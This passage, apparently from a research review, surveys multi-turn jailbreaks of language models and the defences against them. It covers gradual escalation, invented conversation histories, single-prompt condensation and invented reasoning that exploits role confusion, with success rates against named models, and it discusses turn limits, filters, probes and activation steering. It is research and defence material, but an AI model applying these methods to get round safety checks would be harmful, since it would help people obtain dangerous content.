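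The developer has to choose the turn at which the model should refuse, which is hard when the conversation escalates gradually because each step is so close to the last. Suppose the library wants to train its bot on the conversation in which the notices become steadily less formal. If the bot learns to refuse in turn 2, when the user asks for something shorter and warmer, it will reject many reasonable requests. If it learns to refuse only in turn 5, it also learns that the slang in turn 4 is acceptable. The developer could choose the first reply that breaks the rule, but people could disagree about which one that is, since the friendly notice in turn 2 already uses contractions.

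If every training example ended at the first bad reply, the model would never be trained to refuse after making a mistake. Fabricated histories and many-shot jailbreaking both put it in that position. The data should therefore include conversations in which the model has already given an unsafe answer but then declines to continue.

The developer can check whether the training worked by running the same attack on the model before and after it. An improvement on that attack alone may only mean that the model has learned to recognise its style. A better test would be to train the model on ActorAttack's conversations, whose questions follow a plan, and then attack it with X-Teaming, which is more adaptive.

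The developer also needs to test the model on harmless conversations, especially ones that resemble an attack. A student might ask about the causes of a war, then a particular battle, then the weapons used in it. A model that refused every conversation like this would resist gradual escalation very well, but it would be almost useless for teaching history.

### OpenAI's results before and after

OpenAI has published some results for its own changes, though with few details of the training data. Soon after its August 2025 statement, the company began sending some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Reasoning did not solve the problem that Laban and colleagues studied, since the two reasoning models they tested, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. But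 that experiment tested how well models kept track of a task, and a model that does this poorly could still apply safety rules well.

In October 2025, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* described a new test of long conversations. OpenAI based the conversations on real-world scenarios and chose ones in which the model was likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

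The company reported further gains in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), after updating its policies and training to help ChatGPT notice warning signs that emerge over a conversation. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases where the user might harm someone else.

These figures are hard to compare. A score above 95% can't rise by 50%, so the two tests must have differed in difficulty or measured different things. The later figure also lacks a starting score. If OpenAI means relative improvement, a rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 90% would both count as 50% improvements, but the first would still leave most conversations unsafe.

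OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they concern users who are in distress or might harm others. They don't show how the models would respond to someone who adapts each message to get around a refusal. The company says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where that kind of user is a greater concern.

### Whether training only delays the failure

In the many-shot experiments, safety training only delayed the jailbreak, which is a serious objection to this remedy. If gradual escalation works the same way, training on more conversations would only make the user take a few more steps.

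Training would do better than that if it also reduced the effect of each step. The Bayesian version of the library example showed the effect of lowering the starting odds from 1:99 to 1:9,999. Suppose another kind of training leaves the starting odds at 1:99 but teaches the bot to treat each looser notice as weaker evidence, so each notice multiplies the odds by 1.2 instead of 3.

| Training | Probability after 5 turns | Probability after 9 turns | First turn above 50% |
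|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 99% | 5 |
| Lower starting odds | 2.4% | 66% | 9 |
| Less effect from each turn | 2.5% | 5% | 26 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why developers should test conversations of different lengths. The two kinds of training seem equally good after five turns, but after nine, the bot with lower starting odds will probably write slang, while the other almost certainly won't.

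OpenAI claims both kinds of improvement for its October 2025 version of GPT-5. In difficult conversations where users ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide, the company found that the new model was safer and that its safety "holds up better over long conversations". This is some evidence that training can do more than postpone a failure, but it does not settle the objection, because an attacker can look for more persuasive steps if each step now has less effect.

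A delay can also be enough if the conversation ends before the bot gives way. With the lower starting odds, a five-turn limit would keep the library bot's probability of giving way at 2.4%. A 30-turn limit would make no practical difference, because the bot would probably give way in the ninth turn.

### Turn limits and fresh starts

Microsoft began to relax Bing's limit almost immediately after introducing it. Users had complained that they could no longer search or chat as effectively, and Microsoft promised to bring back longer conversations.

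| Date | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 5 | 50 |
| A few days later | 6 | 60 |
| June 2023 | 30 | 300 |
| April 2024, licensed business customers | No limit | No limit |

Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reports the June increase. According to OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30 on Bing* (2023), some users still asked for 40 or 50 turns for tasks such as research papers. When Microsoft removed the limits for licensed business customers in 2024, it presented the change as a service improvement, alongside priority access to a newer model.

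Copilot may still limit conversation length. A participant in *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat*, a thread on Microsoft's forum, said that the business version still ends some conversations and that Microsoft doesn't publish the maximum length. For the consumer version, Microsoft (2026) describes filters that check the conversation history before the model replies.

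A strict limit would probably stop some deliberate attacks, but there is only limited evidence for this. Shen and colleagues built an attack with several phases and tested stopping it early. The attack succeeded about 29% to 36% of the time in its opening phases, which are meant to find the model's limits and contradictions in its answers, and 97.6% of the time when the later phases were included. These rates use a lenient standard, under which a reply can count as a success even if only part of it is usable.

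The experiment removed the later techniques along with the later turns, so it doesn't show that length alone made the difference. Someone who knew a chat would end after five turns could skip the opening phases and use the techniques that work. They could also copy useful passages into a new chat.

Starting a new conversation has clearer benefits for ordinary work. Laban and colleagues tested several ways to help GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini when information arrived gradually. The scores below are averages over four kinds of task.

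| How the model received the information | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts in one message, as a list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One fact per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One fact per message, with a reminder of the earlier facts each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One fact per message, then all the facts again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The first and last rows both end with a message that contains everything the model needs. But in the last row, the model's history also includes the earlier conversation, with its own wrong answers, and it scores 14 to 18 points lower. A user whose chat has gone wrong would therefore do better to put the requirements into a new chat than to repeat them in the old one. ChatGPT's reminders to take a break in very long sessions don't provide this benefit, because the history is still there when the user returns to the same chat.

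Starting again takes effort, and a short summary can leave out details that matter later. For the library, starting again would mean explaining the house style in every new chat, unless the instructions already contained it.

Starting a new conversation can also remove information that the model needs to respond safely. Someone may mention suicidal thoughts in one conversation and then, in another, ask a question that looks harmless without that context. To address this, OpenAI has a separate model write "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI says it keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

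In tests that covered several conversations, OpenAI found that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. That result is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't show how often the summaries lead the model to refuse a harmless question on a sensitive subject. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in one could make the model needlessly cautious with a user who had opened a new chat to get away from a misunderstanding.

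## How much of the earlier conversation the result depends on

The four explanations predict different results when someone deletes the early part of a successful conversation. If the slow approach changed what the model treats as normal, the model should go back to refusing. If the user was only looking for a request that works, that request should also work in a new chat.

Early turns can matter for different reasons, though. Suppose the library's staff member gets a notice in full slang on the fifth request. They might have needed to see the first four replies to work out how to word that request. The first four turns might also have to stay in the history for the request to work. If so, the replies in them might have to be the bot's own, or ones the staff member made up might work too.

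### The effective horizon

Wei and colleagues tested whether the early turns have to stay in the history. They took attacks that had already succeeded, deleted requests from the beginning, and sent the remaining requests, word for word, in a new conversation. The model wrote new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final requests that still reaches the original result:

$$H = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_k \ge v - \epsilon\}$$

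Here $v$ is the score a judge gave the original attack, $\tilde{v}_k$ is the score when the model receives only the last $k$ requests, and $\epsilon$ is the largest drop in score the researchers accept. Dividing $H$ by the number of requests in the original conversation gives a ratio for comparing attacks of different lengths. A ratio of 1 means the attack needed every request.

One of their conversations began with a neutral question about inequality and ended with sarcastic remarks about poorer people. The judge scored the chatbot's five replies 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5 for harmfulness, where 5 counts as a success. In a new conversation, the last request alone got a reply that scored 4, but the last two requests together led to a score of 5. The effective horizon is therefore 2, and dividing it by the original five requests gives a ratio of 0.4.

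The researchers measured this ratio for X-Teaming attacks on Llama-3.3-70B and for attacks on Llama 3.1 8B by TROJail, a small model that learns to attack from its successes and failures. In attacks of three or more turns, the ratio averaged about 0.5 to 0.6. Few five-turn X-Teaming attacks succeeded in the first sample of 200 harmful requests, so the researchers repeated the test with 1,500. The ratio averaged 0.512 across the 111 successful five-turn attacks, or about two and a half requests out of five.

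Two-turn attacks had higher average ratios, 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. With two turns the ratio can only be 0.5 or 1, so these averages mean the final request was enough by itself in about 54% of cases for X-Teaming and about 64% for TROJail.

The first half of the conversation often made no difference to the score, which is evidence against the view that a model's resistance falls a little with every turn. A weaker version of that view, in which only the last few turns matter, fits the results better. But the result does depend on the early turns in some conversations. In the swear-word test, the model was much less likely to comply without the first of the three requests.

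The average ratio also depends partly on chance. The researchers replay endings of different lengths and record the shortest one that works, so a lucky reply can make the history seem less important than it is. If the length of the history made no difference and every replay had a 20% chance of reaching the original score, the shortest success would average 2.56 requests among five-turn attacks with at least one successful replay. That is a ratio of 0.51, almost exactly what Wei and colleagues measured.

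A ratio of about one half therefore doesn't show that the model needs half of the conversation, since in this invented case it needs none of the earlier turns. A third of the attacks would also have no successful replay. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating each replay, which would show how the probability of success changes as the history gets shorter.

### Going back with a shorter history

Many failed attacks come close to success and then move away from it. Wei and colleagues gave failed five-turn attacks up to five more turns. They compared continuing from the last turn with going back to the best-scoring turn, keeping either the full history before it or a shortened one.

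The table shows how many percentage points each option added to the success rate, first for X-Teaming and then for ActorBreaker. It lists only the four models from 2026, but the averages also include two older ones, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama-3.3-70B.

| Model | Continuing | Going back, full history | Going back, shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.2 / 6.9 | 11.3 / 6.9 | 20.1 / 16.4 |
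| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.2 / 20.1 | 8.2 / 19.5 | 17.0 / 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10.1 / 4.4 | 13.2 / 5.7 | 18.9 / 11.3 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 3.1 / 10.7 | 3.1 / 8.8 | 10.7 / 13.8 |
| Average of all six models | 8.8 / 14.2 | 10.5 / 14.2 | 17.4 / 19.2 |

Going back with the full history was hardly better than continuing, so leaving the failed turns at the end in the text seems to have done little harm. Removing early turns helped more. With a shortened history, X-Teaming's total success rate against GPT-5.6 Luna was 33.9%, compared with 22.0% for continuing.

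Removing some of the early turns made both attacks more successful on all six models, which suggests that not every early turn weakens the model's resistance. Some may make the model more likely to treat the subject as sensitive, or lead the conversation in a direction that doesn't help the attack, but the experiment doesn't show which.

Extra attempts could explain part of the gain, because finding a suitable shorter history takes additional messages. ActorBreaker averaged 8.6 messages per harmful request with the shortened history and 6.1 with either alternative. But X-Teaming used slightly fewer messages in total with the shortened history, 16.3 compared with 16.6 and 17.1 with the alternatives, because its attacks finished sooner. Extra attempts therefore can't easily explain X-Teaming's improvement.

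### What a filter learns from the early turns

Even if an attack needs only its last two requests, a filter may need more of the conversation. Wei and colleagues ran a related test on TurnGate, a filter that reads the conversation at each turn and decides whether to block it. In its original training, TurnGate learns each decision from the consequences at that turn and every later one. They also trained versions that learned only from the next few turns, or only from the current one.

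Training the filter to learn only from the current turn made almost no difference once each version had a suitable blocking threshold. On a combined measure of blocking harmful conversations at the right time and allowing harmless ones, that version scored 0.661 and the original scored 0.664. The result could make such filters simpler to train, but it doesn't show that they can ignore the early turns, because every version still read the whole conversation.

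The test also shows that refusing at the right moment is hard. With its adjusted threshold, the original version blocked 40% of harmful conversations at exactly the right turn, blocked 38% too early, and missed 22%. It also blocked 22% of the harmless conversations.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports that a different detector's accuracy on a collection of multi-turn conversations rose from 77.2% when it was given only the current message to 89.3% when it was given all the user's messages so far. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The detector flagged 51.2% of harmless conversations without the earlier messages and 22.0% with them, while the share of harmful conversations it missed fell from 6.3% to 4.2%.

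Early turns can therefore help a filter detect an attack even when the attack no longer depends on them. But someone who has found an ending that works can use it in a new chat, where the filter receives only the ending. A company would have to link the two chats for the early turns to still help the filter.

### The same conversation in one message

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, went further and removed the separate turns. They took 537 conversations in which human testers had jailbroken a model and used their method, M2S, to condense the tester's messages in each one into a single prompt, leaving out the model's replies. The single prompts succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 67.0% to 88.5% for the original conversations.

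The researchers tried three M2S formats on each conversation and counted the best result, so the headline rates reflect three attempts. The table also shows the average for a single format.

| Model | Original conversation | One prompt, average format | One prompt, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 78.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 86.4% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 61.6% | 70.6% |
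| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 87.7% | 95.9% |

Across the four models, the single-prompt formats succeeded 78.5% of the time on average, and the original conversations succeeded 76.8% of the time, so one prompt worked about as well as a conversation on these older models. Having three tries gave a larger advantage.

These rates count any reply that scores at least 0.25 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. When only a score of 1 counted, the conversations did better than the single prompts on GPT-4o mini, succeeding 31.7% of the time compared with 15.6% to 22.9%. Some tactics also needed several turns, such as asking the model to continue after it had refused.

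M2S shows that the model doesn't need to have agreed to anything in earlier turns. This is evidence against the foot-in-the-door comparison and against the idea that an attack must make the model trust a false record. It is weaker evidence against the effect of accumulated text, because the single prompt still contains all the earlier requests. The model also answers those requests before it reaches the last one, so its own related text can build up within a single reply.

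In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about the value of separate turns. For each of 50 harmful requests, an automated search produced a simulated dialogue that included replies the model had never given. The researchers then sent four open models three versions, each in a single call: the final request alone, the whole dialogue inside one user message, and the same dialogue with role labels, so that the invented replies looked like the model's own.

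On average, the final request alone produced a nearly complete or complete harmful answer 37.5% of the time. The unlabelled dialogue raised this to 73.5%, and the labelled one to 97.5%. For complete answers alone, the rates were 9.0%, 29.0% and 90.0%.

The first increase shows that related text helps even when nothing indicates that the model wrote any of it, as the accumulation view predicts. The second increase fits the view that models rely on a history the user can write, since only the apparent source of the words changes.

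The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the labels. The search made up to 100 attempts per request to find dialogues that worked in the labelled form. A search for the best single message might have found text that worked better than these dialogues do when combined into one message. The dialogues also usually begin with invented operator instructions, which lose their special label when everything goes into the user's message, so part of the difference could come from the instructions instead of the replies.

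Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also sent 40 of their most successful dialogues, unchanged, to five closed models. The dialogues produced a complete or nearly complete harmful answer 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7. A conversation the model never took part in can evidently be enough to get a harmful answer, although the effect varies widely between developers. These figures don't show how much the earlier conversation added, because that would require sending the same requests to the same models without it.

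### Whether more turns help

Results from *MultiBreak*, a collection of conversations with two to six turns, seem to contradict the finding that about half of a conversation is enough. The conversations' advantage over single prompts grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harmful request where single prompts succeeded least often, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

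The user's messages in these conversations follow a fixed script, so the extra turns can't have helped an attacker adapt to the replies during the test. Any benefit must come from the messages themselves or from the history they create. This favours the accumulation view, or the view that safety training covers too few long conversations.

But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers built the collection from conversations that had already worked on several models. That probably gave the conversations an advantage over the single prompts. The six-turn conversations could also have better final requests than the two-turn ones. If so, the results of *MultiBreak* and the effective-horizon study could both be correct, and the last two requests of a six-turn conversation would work almost as well without the first four.

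A smaller test in the same paper suggests that the benefit of adding turns doesn't keep growing. It used 50 new harmful requests and compared the original single prompts with conversations of two to six turns and of seven to ten turns. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate rose from 8.0% to 20.8% and then fell to 14.8%. On the other two models, the success rate was only one or two points higher with the longer conversations than with the shorter ones.

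If models refused less just because a conversation was longer than their training examples, seven to ten turns should probably have worked better than that. Wei and colleagues also found that shortening the history made attacks more successful, which is hard to explain this way. The training explanation could still be right if the important gap in the training examples is short conversations that approach a harmful request indirectly.

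### Finding, keeping and inventing the early turns

The effective-horizon study replays attacks that already work, so it can't show whether the early turns helped someone find the later ones. Wei and colleagues stress this limit, but another of their experiments suggests that early turns do help. When training TROJail's attacking model, they varied how much credit each request received for a successful attack. Giving no credit to requests before the effective horizon made the attacks less successful in four of nine tests, while giving those requests a little credit improved the results in all nine.

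An attack can also use a conversation to write its final request and then discard the conversation. In *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their attack succeeded about as often when they removed the dialogue that had helped produce the request. This supports the search view, in which the conversation is mainly a way to find good wording. So does the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, in which the two strongest question writers were the ones that adapted to the model's replies.

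The evidence is more mixed on whether the early turns must stay in the history. The shortened histories suggest that many aren't needed, and M2S shows that they don't need to be separate turns. But the four questions in the CHASE tests worked more often when sent in separate turns than in one message. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) also found that the number of Crescendo turns in the history significantly changed models' internal representation of the final harmful reply. That result supports the accumulation view, but a different internal representation doesn't always lead to a different answer.

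The evidence is clearer that the early turns don't have to be genuine. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' dialogues were simulations, the CHASE histories came from another model, and the Context Compliance Attack used a short invented exchange, yet all three often worked. These results support the view that models treat their history as genuine, but ordinary in-context learning could also explain them, since it would work with invented text too. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled dialogues is the most useful evidence here because it separates the effect of the content from that of its apparent author.

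### An experiment that could decide between them

A better test would keep the final request exactly the same and change only what comes before it. The researchers would need final requests that make sense by themselves, because a request for a paragraph using "it" is meaningless without the earlier turns. They would send each request to the model in five conditions:

- alone
- after an unrelated, friendly conversation of the same length
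- after the original conversation, with the model's own replies
- after the same conversation, with equally relevant replies by another model in place of the model's own
- with the original conversation quoted inside the user's message.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Main prediction |
|---|---|
| The conversation changes what the model treats as normal | The related conversation works much better than the unrelated one, even when it is only a quotation |
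| Success comes from repeated attempts | The final request works about equally well in all five conditions |
| The model trusts a history the user can write | The conversation works much better as history than as a quotation, whoever wrote the replies |
| Safety training covers too few long conversations | The unrelated conversation helps nearly as much as the related one |

If the related conversation worked better than the unrelated one, and better still as chat history than as a quotation, both its content and its apparent author would matter. The size of each difference would show how much each factor contributes. Researchers could also shorten the original conversation one turn at a time to see where its effect begins.

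To measure how much the result depends on the earlier conversation, researchers would need to sample many replies in every condition, instead of recording whether one replay succeeds. They should also choose the attacks using one set of replies and measure them with another, so that a lucky first success doesn't inflate the result for the original conversation. They would need roughly 300 independent replies per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 30%.

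A separate comparison could test whether the conversation helps an attacker find the final request. Two automated attackers would get the same number of messages and could both learn from every reply, but one could build on its earlier turns while the other would have to start a new chat for each request. Researchers would then test each attacker's best final request without any earlier messages. If the first attacker's requests worked better, the conversation would have helped the attacker find them, even though the requests worked without it.

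## What changes inside the model, and whether it notices rewritten messages

When a chatbot complies with a harmful request at the end of a long conversation, its reply doesn't show why. The model may no longer distinguish the request from a harmless one, or it may still distinguish them but comply because something else in the conversation outweighs the difference. A monitor that reads the model's internal state could still catch the attack in the second case, but would have little to detect in the first.

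### Activations, probes and directions

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for it, called activations. In Llama 3 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. The activations depend on the token and everything before it, so the same word has different activations in different conversations.

Researchers look for patterns by comparing activations on contrasting texts. Suppose the library's bot had only two activations per token, averaging (5, 2) in formal English and (1, 2) in slang. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 0), a direction that separates formal text from slang. Scaled to length 1, it is $v = (1, 0)$. To measure where a new reply falls along this direction, researchers multiply its activations $h$ by $v$, number by number, and add up the results. The sum is called a projection and written $\langle h, v\rangle$.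 A reply with activations (3, 7) has a projection of 3, halfway between the averages for slang (1) and formal English (5). The 7 doesn't affect the projection and might reflect the subject of the notice.

Researchers also use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a label from activations. Probes and projections only measure the model's state. A probe can pick up something that merely correlates with the property of interest, and even a correctly identified property may not influence the reply. To test for influence, researchers can steer the model by changing its activations while it runs, for example by adding a multiple of $v$. If steering made the library bot write formally again, that would show that the direction affects the bot's style as well as reflecting it.

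### The final reply of a Crescendo conversation

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Microsoft researchers, including two of Crescendo's inventors, used probes to examine successful Crescendo attacks. They studied Llama 3 8B and a version hardened with "circuit breakers", a training method that alters a model's activations on harmful text so that the model can't continue writing it. They trained the probes on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign exchanges, each with a single request and reply. The probes correctly classified over 99% of tokens in exchanges held out of training.

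The researchers then took the final harmful reply from each of five conversations and varied the number of turns before it, keeping the reply's wording fixed. As they added turns, the probes tended to classify fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, and the sharpest drop usually came with the first added turn. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the share of tokens classified as harmful rose again.

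The reply's words never changed, so the difference must come from the text before it. This supports the view that the accumulated conversation changes what the model treats as normal, and suggests that the model stops distinguishing the harmful answer from a harmless one.

However, the researchers applied the probes to the reply, so the results show the model's state after it had begun to comply, not while it was deciding. They acknowledge that the probes may have detected some other difference between single exchanges and Crescendo conversations. They also examined only successful attacks and didn't steer the models. A causal test would push the activations back toward the harmful side during the last turn. If the model then refused, the loss of that signal would help explain the attack, whereas if it still complied, the attack probably works for another reason.

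Two further tests examined whether the model's earlier replies mattered. Putting the whole conversation into one user message gave nearly identical probe results, and the attack generally still worked. Preventing the final reply from drawing on the earlier replies made it look more harmful in some conversations but changed little in others, where the user's messages apparently had most of the effect. So the attack didn't require the model to see the earlier replies as its own, which counts against the view that the flaw is the model's trust in the history.

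That result is hard to reconcile with the tests by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, in which role labels made the same dialogues more effective. But their search favoured labelled dialogues, and the Microsoft researchers mainly compared activations in five handmade conversations. The labels may also matter more in some models than in others.

The circuit breakers provide some evidence for the fourth explanation, that safety training covers too few long conversations. In earlier research, they cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo still succeeded 54.2% of the time against the model with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the original. The defence was trained on single exchanges and seems to have carried over poorly to conversations. But Crescendo could also backtrack up to ten times per run, which may explain part of its higher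 success rate compared with the single-turn attacks.

### Drift along the assistant axis

A model can also change the character it plays. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that measures how far it has moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The researchers subtracted the average activations across these roles from those of the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

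The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing. They drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody was trying to jailbreak them.

The drift may not build up from turn to turn, even though it looks gradual. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. A model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, and the drift may be gradual simply because the user's messages become steadily more emotional or probing. The effect of the latest message is hard to separate from that of the earlier conversation, because each message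 also responds to what came before.

A model can also return to its usual role. In one test, a user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and Qwen's activations moved away from the assistant end. After several ordinary requests for explanations, they moved back, and Qwen refused the next harmful question in half of the runs. The companion bot that suddenly dropped its demon persona may have changed in a similar way, but its activations are unknown.

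To test whether drift makes harmful replies more likely, Lu and colleagues put the models into different roles in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The models' position on the axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The particular role also mattered, as models playing a demon gave more harmful replies than models playing an angel, though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

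The researchers went beyond this correlation by limiting how far the activations could move:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest projection the researchers allow. If $\tau$ is 3, the formula raises a token's projection of 1 to 3 but leaves a projection of 4 unchanged. Applying the formula at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without an overall loss on four tests of ability. It also made replies safer when the researchers replayed some conversations that had gone wrong.

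This is good evidence that the position on the axis affects behaviour. However, the jailbreaks in the main test assigned a role outright, and the researchers did not test Crescendo. The axis also doesn't measure whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A model playing a criminal could represent a request as criminal and answer it for that reason, as the character would.

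### A warning signal in the gradients

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a different internal signal. GradSafe, an existing detector, pairs a user's text with the reply "Sure" and computes a gradient, which describes how small changes to the model's weights would affect the probability of that reply. Unsafe requests tend to produce similar gradients, so the detector compares each new gradient with an average from known unsafe examples:

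$$S(x) = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta L(x, \text{"Sure"}),\ g_{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

Here, $x$ is the user's text, $L$ measures how unlikely the reply "Sure" is under the model, $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to a selected set of weights, and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average unsafe gradient. The cosine is close to 1 when the two gradients point in nearly the same direction.

The researchers applied this to groups of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score in each conversation. They compared 537 human-written jailbreaks and 149 successful automated Crescendo attacks with 2,000 real conversations from ordinary use. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

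| User messages scored together | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human attacks, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, the signal became less useful as the detector scored more messages at once. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which harmless messages pull the combined gradient away from the unsafe one. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen, where scoring all the messages together worked best, though still poorly.

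Successful Crescendo attacks mostly scored lower than ordinary conversations. The researchers suggest this is because the user's messages stay close to harmless ones until the model itself writes the unsafe content. Length may also have contributed. A longer conversation has more chances to produce one high score, and the Crescendo conversations were short, with a median of three user messages. But length can't explain the result in the bottom row, where each conversation gets only one score.

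The test doesn't show that Llama stops registering the danger by the end of a Crescendo conversation, because the detector left out all the model's replies. It scored a text that the model never read in that form during the attack, and a request that refers back to a reply may mean little without it. The researchers also compared groups of different sizes instead of following the signal from turn to turn. They conclude that gradients can help to detect multi-turn attacks, but that developers need to calibrate such detectors on real conversations and check them on each model and type of attack. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of artificial harmless conversations flagged 91% of real ones.

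### Confusion about who is speaking

A model that accepted its conversation history as genuine would need some internal representation of who wrote each part. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes to measure this representation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles: system, user, tool output, the model's reasoning and its reply. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only how the markers affected the activations.

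In a test on a conversation about gardening in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the probes gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as the user's words. The style of the text apparently identified it as reasoning regardless of the markers. In a broader test on four models, text written like a user's message but marked as tool output still got a probability of 76% to 88% of being the user's.

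The researchers then exploited this weakness by adding invented reasoning, written in the target model's style, to harmful requests. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time on average across six OpenAI models, which had refused almost all of the requests without the added reasoning. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. When the researchers rewrote the invented reasoning in a different style but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Willison (2026) remarks that the style of a text seems to influence models more than its actual role.

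This supports a version of the third explanation in which the model trusts text that sounds like its own, wherever it appears. That would also explain the Microsoft result, since merging a conversation into one message removes the role markers but keeps the model's style. However, Ye and colleagues tested invented reasoning and commands to AI agents, not invented earlier replies.

The researchers' measurements inside the model predicted success well. Attacks in the group that looked least like the model's reasoning worked 9% of the time, and those in the group that looked most like it worked 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that confusion about roles drives the attack. The rewriting experiment shows that wording affects success, but wording could also affect it in other ways, such as by making the text look more or less like a familiar jailbreak. To show that role confusion is responsible,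 they would need to change the role signal inside the model without changing the text.

### Whether a model recognises words it didn't write

Anthropic tried this kind of intervention in October 2025, in work now available as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers prefilled Claude Opus 4.1's reply with a word that didn't belong there. Afterwards, the model typically described the word as unintended. It might have done so only because the word was out of place, so the researchers also added a pattern representing the word to the model's activations from before the prefill, as if the model had already been thinking of it. This made the model more likely to accept the word as intended. Adding the same pattern after the prefill did not have this effect.

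Opus 4.1 therefore seems to use something like a record of its earlier intentions, at least when asked about a single odd word. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the experimenters changed the internal state and the model's answer changed with it.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B. If a user asks the model to think of a food and someone prefills its reply with an opening about haggis, the model can often report the prefill when asked. When the researchers replaced the information the model had stored while reading the question with information from a question that did ask about haggis, the model usually stopped reporting a prefill. Across five subject areas, the replacement reduced the probability of such a report from between 56% and 99% to 16% in one area and below 1% in the other four.

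The researchers could also make the model disown replies it had written freely. The replacement worked even after the model had finished its reply, which suggests that the model compares the reply with the stored intention only when it has to answer the question. That could explain why a model rarely objects to an invented reply during an ordinary conversation.

The same study found another, less explicit kind of recognition. Five models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts, and each model was more certain about the next word when reading its own answer than when reading another model's. This difference was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The difference seems to depend partly on how surprising each word is to the model. When the researchers steered a model's internal representation of surprise upward, the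 model became less certain about the next word. But changing that representation didn't affect whether the model reported a prefill, so the two kinds of recognition appear to use different mechanisms.

A model might therefore react to a reply it didn't write without being able to identify it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities using harmless preferences, such as independent versus blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered consistently, and inserted text arguing for the opposite answer. They then asked the model whether any of its earlier words had been inserted, and checked whether it had returned to its usual preference.

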